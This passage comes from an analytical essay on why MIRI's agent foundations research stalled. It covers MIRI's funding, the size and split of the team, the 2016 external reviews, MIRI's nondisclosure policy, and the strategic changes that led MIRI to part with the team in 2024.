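- 2018: MIRI raised just over $5.1 million by its own count, which differs slightly from the tax filing. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million of this, or about 27%. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.02 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants of $529,000.
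- 2019: Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant recommendation of $2,652,500 over two years. Half of that sum is 29% of the year's contributions, and the whole of it is 58%.
- 2020: MIRI (2020) reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore about 69% at the time of the report.

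MIRI did have many smaller donors. In 2018, 637 contributors gave it money, and 345 of them gave a total of $946,981 in its end-of-year fundraiser (MIRI 2018). That was only about a quarter of the year's spending, so it could not have paid for MIRI's expansion. When MIRI set its fundraising targets in late 2017, it calculated how much it needed from other donors on top of Open Philanthropy's support.

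In 2021, MIRI received more than three times as much in contributions as in any earlier year. It then paid for most of its work from reserves and held no formal fundraisers. At the end of 2023, it had enough for almost three more years at that year's rate of spending, so it no longer needed Open Philanthropy or any other donor to renew a grant to keep a handful of mathematicians employed.

### Were a dozen people enough?

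MIRI's group had four to seven people. On Kenna and Berche's measure, that was large enough if agent foundations resembles pure mathematics, where the critical mass is two. If the field is closer to applied mathematics, the group was near the critical mass of about six, and if it is closer to philosophy, the group was too small. The second premise is therefore weak if it means that the researchers had too few colleagues to work well.

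One might go further and argue that a dozen able people are enough for almost any problem in mathematics. Five people wrote *Logical Induction*, and three solved the grain of truth problem in the form MIRI had posed. Hiring also takes up existing researchers' time, as MIRI found with its workshops in 2013. MIRI's reason for expanding in 2018 supports this view, since it expected a larger team to help its engineering work much more than its mathematics.

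The main reply is that the dozen researchers were divided among several problems. In 2020, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work. Demski was developing a third approach, on how an AI could learn standards of good reasoning and behaviour from people whose feedback may be wrong. These theories use different mathematics, and a theorem in one does not automatically help with the others. In 2019, MIRI had written that individual researchers' views and tastes largely determined its mathematical work, and that it did not expect them to share one view of the problem.

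By Kenna and Berche's formula, twelve people in one group form 66 pairs, while four groups of three form only 3 pairs each, or 12 in total. If people can help only those who work in the same framework, splitting the twelve evenly across four frameworks removes more than four-fifths of the possible collaborations.

That calculation exaggerates the loss, because the researchers did learn from each other. Demski wrote an illustrated explanation of one of Eisenstat's results, and by the end of 2018 he had moved towards an approach to learning similar to Kosoy's. Alex Appel worked on oracles and decision theory before he joined Kosoy in developing infra-Bayesianism. If the work was like pure mathematics, collaboration also mattered less than the formula suggests, because mathematicians often divide into small groups without harm.

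Some separation may also be normal in a young field. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur mapped who wrote papers with whom in eight fields. The networks began small and disconnected, and their structure changed as the fields developed. The separate frameworks in agent foundations in 2020 are therefore what one would expect in a field that had not yet matured, and are not proof that it was failing.

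However, the division made the research fragile. Each framework had only one or two people working on it, so if one left, there might be no one who understood it well enough to continue. The larger community in mathematics would normally include such a person. More researchers might therefore have helped more by ensuring that existing results were used than by proving new ones.

### Replacing the people who left

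The field recruited successfully for a while, and by 2018 a dozen people were producing public results. Appel, for example, was a MIRI contractor and summer intern in 2018, and two years later he was helping to develop a major new theory.

There is much less evidence of new researchers joining after 2018. MIRI's three most prominent public lines of agent foundations research in 2020 came from Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy and Appel, who were all already on the 2018 list. MIRI's research staff had grown considerably over the same period.

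Ideas from agent foundations spread more successfully than the field grew. In 2019, MIRI was delighted with how much discussion and research had followed from the paper on subsystem alignment by Hubinger and colleagues. But people who take up these ideas may use them in another field. Hubinger joined MIRI and worked on making machine learning systems safe rather than on a general theory of agency. This was a success for AI safety, but it did not give Garrabrant or Demski a new colleague working on their problems.

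These cases are too few to calculate an R₀. That would require yearly counts of active authors, like those Bettencourt and colleagues made for Feynman diagrams, and a way to separate recruitment by researchers from hiring by MIRI. The record suggests that agent foundations in the narrow sense grew until about 2018 and then stopped growing, but it does not suggest that the field was bound to shrink. The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven.

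### Depending on MIRI

The premise is much stronger if it means that the field depended on a sponsor. There is no standard formula for this dependence, but a simple measure is the share of full-time researchers who would lose their pay if one organisation changed its plans. If MIRI employed five of the field's ten full-time researchers, for example, the share would be half. The actual share is uncertain for the same reasons as the headcounts, but it was certainly large, as the team's search for money in 2024 showed.

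Until 2020, MIRI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, and most full-time researchers in agent foundations relied on MIRI. Large donations in 2021 made MIRI much less dependent on its funders but left the researchers just as dependent on MIRI. MIRI could now afford to keep the team, so the main risk to the team was a change in MIRI's priorities.

Hiring more mathematicians at MIRI would not have removed that risk. Seven researchers spread across three employers could have withstood the loss of one employer more easily than twenty who all worked for MIRI.

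## The lack of an academic home

Researchers in most fields don't depend on one employer, because many universities hire people to work on the field's questions. Agent foundations had a little of each thing that makes up an academic home: university posts, doctoral supervision, journals and conferences that cover the field's questions, referees who know the earlier work, and some agreement about which problems are open and what would count as solving them.

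### Students and posts

MIRI recruited mathematicians mainly through internships and its summer programme. In 2018 Soares told applicants that they did not need a doctorate or research experience. This let in people whom a university might have turned away. But a short programme cannot replace a supervisor who reads a student's drafts for several years.

A few doctoral students worked on the field's problems under supervisors in neighbouring subjects. Jan Leike, supervised by Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, included the work on the grain of truth problem in his 2016 thesis. Caspar Oesterheld developed the theory of bounded inductive rationality as Vincent Conitzer's student at Carnegie Mellon. Leike also worked in reinforcement learning and Oesterheld in game theory, so both could look for jobs in those established fields.

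No university had a group devoted mainly to agent foundations in the narrow sense. In 2018, Soares counted three other teams dedicated to technical alignment, and only one, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, was at a university. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute employed Stuart Armstrong but covered many other subjects. A university can also be an unreliable sponsor. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024, two months before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team.

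### Where the papers appeared

In September 2016, Soares cited twelve research papers by MIRI's staff and collaborators. Six had appeared at conferences or workshops, and the other six were preprints, working papers or drafts. None was in a journal. Adding some of the better-known later papers gives this incomplete list:

| Year | Subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Self-reference in self-improving agents | Artificial General Intelligence |
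| 2015 | A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | Interactive Theorem Proving |
| 2015 | Reflective oracles | Logic, Rationality, and Interaction |
| 2016 | An early approach to logical uncertainty | Artificial General Intelligence |
| 2016 | The grain of truth problem | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence |
| 2016 | Subgoals that agents with different goals share | Workshop at the AAAI conference |
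| 2017 | Logical induction, short version | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge |
| 2019 | Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* |
| 2020 | Functional decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy* |
| 2023 | Bounded inductive rationality | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge |

These ten papers appeared in eight places, so someone who followed only one place would have seen at most two of the papers. Soares complained in 2018 that AI had no venue for a paper reporting that its authors had become a little less confused about something. He was somewhat too pessimistic, because Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference shared by computer scientists, economists and philosophers, suited the field quite well, and its referees accepted two of the most important papers on the list.

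Much of the other work appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. Readers there could respond within hours, and the debate over functional decision theory shows that some of the criticism was good. But nobody has to check a proof before it goes online, or answer an objection afterwards. Some outsiders also gave posts less weight. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a survey of organisations that work on AI risk, concentrated on published articles at the expense of blog posts.

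### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged something like the refereeing that an academic discipline provides. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy recruited eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

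The public reviews cover only three of the five results. One of the others was an unfinished draft. The other was logical induction, now the field's best-known result, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff heard a presentation of it, but no external reviewer assessed it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by the advisers. The external reviewers answered questions about novelty, technical quality, clarity and significance, and estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The advisers considered whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

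| Paper | Difficulty, according to external reviewers | Promise, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | "Fairly typical"; "less promising than usual" |
| Inductive coherence: probabilities that respect logical relations | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
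| Predicting computations whose results arrive ever later | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus time to write a correct proof; a day or two for a competent graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The theorem-prover paper received the best reviews. Its external reviewer called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, but wanted to see the method applied to a real program that updates itself. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew, but was unexcited by it as safety research because they expected future AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

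An external reviewer of the inductive coherence paper objected that its algorithm was extremely slow and suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value. The second point was good criticism, since Garrabrant and colleagues soon proved a similar limit for logical induction. The paper on delayed results received the worst reviews. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof, and another said it added very little to existing knowledge.

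Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Their view is the most direct support for the idea that the field suffered from lacking an academic home, but it is an impression formed from a few papers.

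Partly because of the reviews, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered. The full sum would have paid for four to six more researchers.

### Soares's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of the criticism. He conceded that the proof in the paper on delayed results was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote the missing clarifications, so a careful outside reader had improved the paper, as a referee should.

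The same reviewer had asked why the paper did not use a standard forecasting method that combines several experts' predictions and gives more weight to experts with better records. Soares replied that the paper had described a case where this method fails. In a simplified version, someone tosses a fair coin once and uses the result as the answer to 1,000 questions, but reveals the answers only after all 1,000 predictions. One expert always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and a third always says 50%. If the coin lands heads, the first expert seems to have been right 1,000 times, although there was only one toss. The method then gives this expert almost all the weight in predicting the next coin, when it should give that weight to the third.

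Soares agreed that neither of the two papers on probability was compelling by itself. One presented a method that respected logical relations between statements, and the other presented a method that learned from observed patterns. The obvious ways of doing these two things seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who judged the papers separately could easily have missed this connection.

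That is a reasonable defence of the papers, but MIRI was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. One adviser noted that the inductive coherence paper did not mention safety. In 2018 Soares apologised that all the papers he had written for academic publication explained poorly what he had been confused about. Specialists in an established field can leave out such explanations because their referees already know why a problem matters, but MIRI's reviewers did not.

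Before the external reviews, Soares predicted that each of the three papers would most likely get a middling response, with probabilities between 57% and 65%. He gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10% chance of a good response, and it got one, though from a single reviewer. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He was roughly right about the general reception, but wrong about which paper would impress reviewers and about how sound the proofs were.

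MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reception is only weak evidence that the work was bad. But the prediction doesn't show that the work was good, and if it was right, outsiders have no obvious way to tell.

MIRI's poor relations with universities also had to do with how it communicated. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that others would associate them with MIRI. Soares thought the problems were "an awkward fit for academia", and that this was partly why a nonprofit should work on them. He believed MIRI had found its most interesting results by asking easy questions where other researchers were not looking.

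### Nondisclosure by default

In November 2018, MIRI moved further from academic practice. Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would benefit safety in a specific way.

One reason was that a better understanding of AI might also help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Soares thought that MIRI's results could turn out like either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and that it might take many years to find out which. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. It does not make computers faster, and an AI safety result like it would be harmless to share. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery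 of machine learning.

He also thought that secrecy would help researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding new ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether the ideas could be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Secrecy would also save the time they had spent explaining half-formed ideas to people who, in Soares's experience, usually misunderstood them.

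Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from visitors and people elsewhere. Researchers outside MIRI would no longer benefit from its latest ideas. He still expected "a significant net speed-up".

The policy covered MIRI's research overall, but it hid much less of agent foundations than of the engineering-heavy work. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which announced the policy, also listed *Embedded Agency* and several new posts about decision theory. Over the next few years, Garrabrant published Cartesian frames and finite factored sets.

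Some work on the field's central problems stayed private. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but that he was not putting much time into writing papers. Nobody outside MIRI could check the result or build on it until he released it, and published progress was slowest on self-trust, the problem that tiling concerns.

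When Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said it would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step. Little of that data became public. Demski's is probably the best available judgement from inside. After leaving in 2024, he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression was that this slowed the work significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He was tired of highly secretive work and planned to discuss more of his research in public, and perhaps to write academic papers.

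Neither side measured how the policy affected the speed of research. Soares had researchers' reports of how freely they thought at closed retreats, but people can feel productive without making progress. Demski could look back on several years under the policy, though he had also just lost his job. His explanation is more convincing for mathematics, where outsiders can find errors the author missed, as the 2016 reviews showed. The engineering-heavy work largely failed under the policy, but it might also have failed if it had been done in public.

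Nondisclosure cannot explain why agent foundations originally lacked an academic home, because MIRI had already been doing this research full-time for almost six years when it adopted the policy. The policy may have made the problem worse. The field in the narrow sense seems to have stopped growing around 2018, and Soares had warned that recruitment would become harder. But MIRI was also hiring mostly engineers by then, so the timing does not show whether nondisclosure or the focus on engineers mattered more.

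### Should the field become more normal?

In the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott discussed how to strengthen agent foundations, broadly defined. MacDermott asked whether it should keep its idiosyncratic form or start to look more like an ordinary academic field. He thought a useful theory of agency might well be within reach, because so few people had spent time looking for one. He therefore wanted many people with different expertise to try, hoping that a small fraction would discover something important.

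Ammann also wanted a wide range of methods, but a fairly narrow set of leading questions. She had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to the risks of AI. Gietelink Oldenziel was harsher about universities. He guessed, without offering evidence, that 90–95% of academic science and engineering was predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. He still thought that small groups of specialists did extremely valuable work, though many were hard for outsiders to judge. He thought the field should bet on many such groups.

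Their most concrete proposal was "Reverse MATS". MATS places junior researchers with experienced mentors in alignment. Under the proposal, a junior person who knew the alignment literature would instead work with a senior academic in a field such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection to alignment. The junior partner could warn the academic about problems that are familiar in alignment but easy for a newcomer to miss. Gietelink Oldenziel thought ideas would persuade academics more than money would, but that academics would need to see that a problem was interesting, tractable and suited to the methods they had spent years learning. MacDermott knew of no good introduction to send them.

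Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that the three had discussed mentoring and grants but no technical problems. He argued that efforts to build a field depend on whether its problems are important and tractable. In his view, a field gets a shared framework when people with many viewpoints agree on which problems matter, and one of their approaches then solves many of them. He suggested starting with specific questions, such as what it means for a goal to have limited scope. People often have such goals, and an AI with limited goals might be safer, but nobody has a satisfactory definition. One of the three agreed and explained that they had mostly been trying out the website's new dialogue feature.

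Another commenter wanted more people to puzzle over agency without setting a fixed research goal. Researchers do not yet know what the basic concepts are, so an early list of problems might lead them all into the same mistake. The commenter cited Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday, whose open-ended work came before their theories. Like Soares's historical cases, these examples are hand-picked successes. Kwa's advice is more useful for recruiting academics, because nobody can tell whether an academic's methods suit a problem that has not been stated.

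Altair compared agent foundations to climate science. Many climate scientists chose their field because they want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate as a physical system. Their journals do not reject papers for having no clear use in reducing that harm. Altair thought researchers in agent foundations should likewise study how goals work and how stable they are, while other researchers study how to give AI systems goals that are good for people.

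This division would make it easier for agent foundations to become an academic subject, because a referee could assess a result without first accepting MIRI's view of AI risk. But the comparison with climate science is limited, because climate scientists can test their models against temperature records. Altair's later essay, *Agent foundations*, explains that the field fits neither the usual standard of science, where a theory has to match observations, nor that of mathematics, where theorems only have to follow from axioms. Researchers do not agree on how to tell whether a correct theorem about agents describes anything that matters.

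Agent foundations researchers disagreed even about what they were studying. One commenter on the dialogue compared the field to non-Euclidean geometry because the field describes a strange world where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. Another replied that a major goal was to find theories that do not need such assumptions.

### Would universities have made a difference?

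Universities could have supplied more researchers. If four professors had each supervised three doctoral students at a time, and each student had taken five years, they would have produced 24 graduates in ten years. If only a quarter had stayed in the field, that would be six researchers, about as many as MIRI had working on agent foundations in 2020. Students also help spread ideas, as they did with Feynman diagrams.

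Professors might not have assigned students to these problems. The reviewer of the theorem-prover paper estimated that the world's universities could train a few students a year with the necessary skills, but wrote that most of this teaching went to "other, more fashionable topics".

Professors might also have changed the research questions. One external reviewer of the paper on delayed results thought it would be far better to model delays realistically and design efficient algorithms for them. An adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go. Both suggestions were sensible and would have led to papers that are easier to publish. Soares replied to the adviser that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do such work. The same advice from a supervisor a year earlier might have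 prevented the development of logical induction, which grew out of the impractical versions of these problems.

But academic pressure would not always have been harmful. The reviewer who criticised the inductive coherence paper most thoroughly was enthusiastic about the general subject and studying how to make good decisions with limited computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues turned from logical induction to decisions only several years later. An interested professor might have suggested this direction much sooner.

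Decision theory weakens the argument that universities would have prevented the stall, because the general subject already had an academic home. Philosophers had students, academic posts and journals throughout, but they produced no accepted account of logical counterfactuals, and most never worked on MIRI's version of the question.

MIRI's work did better in game theory, which also had university departments. Researchers there didn't have to accept a new account of rationality to take up its work on programs that read each other's code. They only had to accept the rules of a game and prove what the players would do.

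The difference may only reflect that the game-theoretic questions were easier, but it suggests that universities help most once a problem is defined precisely enough for an outsider to work on. Several open questions about logical induction were already that precise in 2016, and a few doctoral students might have made real progress on them. Logical counterfactuals still lacked a definition, so it is much less clear what a supervisor could have asked a student to prove.

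## MIRI's withdrawal, 2017 to 2024

Because no university housed the field, MIRI's priorities largely determined how many people could work on agent foundations full-time. MIRI changed those priorities in 2017, in December 2020, and again in 2023 and 2024. Each change is evidence for something different, though people sometimes merge them into one story in which MIRI tried agent foundations, found that it had failed and dropped it. MIRI's own statements contradict that story.

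### The change of 2017

MIRI changed course in 2017 mainly because its senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, sooner than before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons for this. AI research was attracting more money and attention, and leading laboratories had openly made AGI their goal. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had used existing techniques to go from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best within a few months. MIRI concluded that AI might need fewer new ideas than expected to match people in other areas.

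MIRI changed its forecasts only modestly. It still assigned medium-to-high probability to AGI not being developed by 2035, and its researchers disagreed about the date. But an earlier arrival would leave less time for theory to produce useful results, and would make the first AGI systems more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems.

Hiring was another reason. Soares explained in 2018 that the only way MIRI had previously known to speed up its research was to add "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", whose taste in research had to match the team's very closely. The new directions could use good engineers from many backgrounds. MIRI could also afford both kinds of work, since donations had risen sharply in 2017, with about 42% of them in cryptocurrency.

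If Soares was right about hiring, money alone could not have brought agent foundations to critical mass quickly. But his account doesn't show whether suitable mathematicians were scarce or MIRI's taste was too narrow, since either would have kept the team small.

The new research had three main themes. The first was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and align. The second was to find parts of thinking that could be very transparent. The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical use in this work, because the new methods would not soon be used for tasks such as classifying images.

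The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Agent foundations therefore lost much of the attention of Soares and Fallenstein, who had written its 2014 agenda.

The agent foundations agenda kept its team, however. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) calls an expanded version of the agenda "a major focus", and the five research hires it names for 2017 include Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who all worked on agent foundations. The agenda MIRI cut back that year was a separate one from 2016 on machine learning systems, which MIRI had found "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. The researchers working on it moved to other projects.

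MIRI also scored its public progress in each area, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". The scores reflect the largest result in an area, so ten modest results count the same as one. MIRI renamed two of the areas between its two reports, and the table gives both names:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Predicted for 2017 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, later embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
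| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection, later robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The fall in the first row followed the publication of logical induction and the grain of truth result. Soares had predicted this fall, based partly on how many hours researchers would spend on each area and partly on how easy he expected progress to be. He was wrong about robust delegation, where MIRI reported significant progress on tiling and a clearer understanding of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once someone optimises for it.

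MIRI graded its own work, and published results on tiling remained scarce for years afterwards, so the scores are weak evidence of what the field achieved. They are better evidence of what MIRI believed when it changed course, which was that agent foundations had just had two good years.

### What failed in 2020

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research "to die soon". By December 2019, MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, it announced that progress had been limited and that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths.

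In a passage quoted in the announcement, Soares wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed". The project was the non-public research he had been most excited about, which aimed at practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. The passage comes under a heading about the "2017-Initiated Research Directions". By failure, Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there.

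In the same announcement, MIRI discussed agent foundations separately, among the programmes it had been running in parallel, and praised Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Demski contributed a list of his own highlights and called his new argument that a bookmaker can exploit agents that follow causal decision theory "a large-ish decision theory result".

The announcement led to the misunderstanding on LessWrong about whether MIRI had given up on agent foundations. Outsiders knew MIRI for logical induction and functional decision theory, and could easily assume that this work had failed. The MIRI staff member who replied said the institute was scaling back the new directions, not the projects linked to agent foundations. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) again applied Soares's words to the research push that began in 2017.

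Soares was unsure why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the domain might be inherently difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed.

Bad execution of the other programme would be almost no evidence about agent foundations, since Garrabrant and Demski were doing different work by different methods. Inherent difficulty, however, might affect both programmes, because they were trying to clear up related confusions.

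A flaw in the theory would matter only if the two programmes shared the flawed part, and they may have shared a good deal. In 2018 Soares called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and warned that anyone unexcited by logical inductors or functional decision theory would probably not be excited by it. But without the technical details, nobody outside MIRI can tell which assumptions the programmes shared. Many at MIRI, including Soares, also still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the project.

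The 2017 programme is also a rough test of the idea that more people would have helped. MIRI chose it partly because it could make use of a larger team, then nearly doubled its research staff in about two years. Progress was still too slow, so a larger team was not enough to make MIRI's research succeed. The test is rough because adding people may affect mathematics differently from engineering, and because fast growth can itself cause bad execution, though MIRI did not say that it had.

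Soares gave another reason for stopping that could apply to any slow research. He thought the alignment field faced a deadline, and that MIRI was better off dropping a sufficiently slow project for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems, even if the slow project might eventually have worked.

### Support without growth

Despite this reasoning, MIRI at first continued to support agent foundations research, though on a smaller scale, while it looked for better plans in 2021 and 2022. According to a footnote in its January 2024 update, the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team".

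In an online discussion after the 2020 announcement, a MIRI staff member said that if an alignment idea had "even a tiny scrap of hope" and was short of money, MIRI would make sure someone funded it. MIRI would commit the whole organisation only to an idea with a significant amount of hope, and the staff member knew of none. Meanwhile, MIRI's researchers could follow whatever paths they thought best.

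Agent foundations presumably met the lower standard but not the higher one. This gave its researchers several years of security and freedom, but it left the field little chance of reaching critical mass because MIRI, its main employer, had stopped trying to recruit for it. MIRI received its largest donations in 2021, so a lack of money does not explain why it stopped.

### Policy before research

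In October 2023, Malo Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive. In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the opportunities that had opened as more people became aware of AI.

Bourgon explained MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and make its case to a broad audience. It would continue its research, probably as a lower priority.

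GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models from OpenAI, were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also become more willing to listen. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

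MIRI was comparing ways to spend its effort. A sponsor can give research a lower priority because something else has become more promising, without thinking any worse of the research. MIRI did become more hopeful about policy, but it also became less hopeful about research.

The decline may be largely due to how soon researchers expected AGI. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how long AGI would take. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52.

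A shorter deadline lowers the value of slow research even if the research is going as well as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has a 5% chance each year of producing the results its sponsor needs. Its chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, within 18 years, but about 37% within nine. A sponsor who comes to expect nine years instead of 18 would therefore lower their estimate of the programme's chance of success by more than a third, without learning anything new about the research.

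Besides the deadline, Bourgon cited how little progress had been made relative to what the problem required, "including at MIRI". According to another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people.

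If they are right, the problems are still worth solving, but hiring even a hundred more mathematicians would probably not solve them in time. Their view supports the explanation that the questions were too hard, rather than that too few people worked on them. It was not a consensus at MIRI, which noted that its staff had different levels of hope.

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had introduced in October 2023 as its new research manager, dissented in a footnote in the strategy update, headed "Lisa comments". She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy and communications in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage in the longer term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on the technical side of regulation, such as safety standards and the measurements they would need. She also expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus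 than from regulation in the next one to three years.

Thiergart, who was in charge of MIRI's research, disagreed with its new priorities and defended research there, but she did not defend agent foundations in its existing form. She mentioned agent foundations only as experience that MIRI could draw on to produce theoretical frameworks in support of regulation, and she did not argue for more work on logical counterfactuals or tiling.

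### The team's departure

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute still supported various technical research programmes. Within about two months, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced rapidly, they grew more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities.

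The field relied on one institute, MIRI, for sponsorship, and the team there depended largely on the hopes of two people.

MIRI's leaders also considered keeping the team but changing its focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a nonprofit receives donations for a group that has no legal status of its own. Donors would have given money specifically for the team, as they already did for AI Impacts, another group MIRI sponsored. MIRI rejected both options, explaining only that parting ways "made the most sense".

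Fiscal sponsorship would probably have cost MIRI little beyond administration, so saving money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One commenter on the announcement had drafted an open letter against the decision, but dropped it after talking to the team. The commenter had come to think that the researchers would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than in one "which was not hopeful about their work". Another commenter thought that some donors who disliked MIRI's politics might fund the research separately. These are plausible reasons for the split, but MIRI did not give them.

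A commenter thought that MIRI should sponsor agent foundations research for use during any pause in AI development. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, but personally thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI was still open to other alignment projects, including ones that would be valuable only if governments managed to pause AI development.

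MIRI said that two of its leaders did not expect significant results soon enough. It did not say that its researchers had answered the main questions, shown that nobody could answer them, or run out of ideas, so none of this shows that the research was exhausted. The leaders' standard for significance was also unusually demanding. They wanted results that would help prevent human extinction, and a theorem that mathematicians went on to use for decades could fall short of that.

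The 2024 decision is therefore weak evidence that the research had stalled. Yudkowsky and Soares knew the field well, including its unpublished work, so their pessimism deserves some weight. But they were predicting how useful the research would be before AGI arrived. Someone who expected AGI much later could have agreed with them about the pace of the work and kept funding it.

### MIRI's later judgement

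In December 2024, after the team had left, MIRI (2024) still held that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It wrote that extinction was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. MIRI continued to support some alignment research, but a member of its communications team, commenting on a forum post by Roko (2024), described the amount as "much less than before".

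This had changed little by late 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It asked for money mainly to expand its communications and policy work, and mentioned that it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research.

During the fundraiser, a sceptical reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded. A MIRI employee, stressing that this was a personal opinion, named the Agent Foundations team as "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had produced a great deal of good research, and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. By contrast, the employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This push was probably the engineering-heavy programme, although the dates are a little late for it.

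This praise is compatible with MIRI's gloomier statements, since research can be good and influential but still too slow to meet a deadline. But the employee was answering a question about why anyone should donate to MIRI, and gave no examples of the ideas that had spread. Many outsiders took up subsystem alignment and very few took up tiling, so the claim fits subsystem alignment much better.

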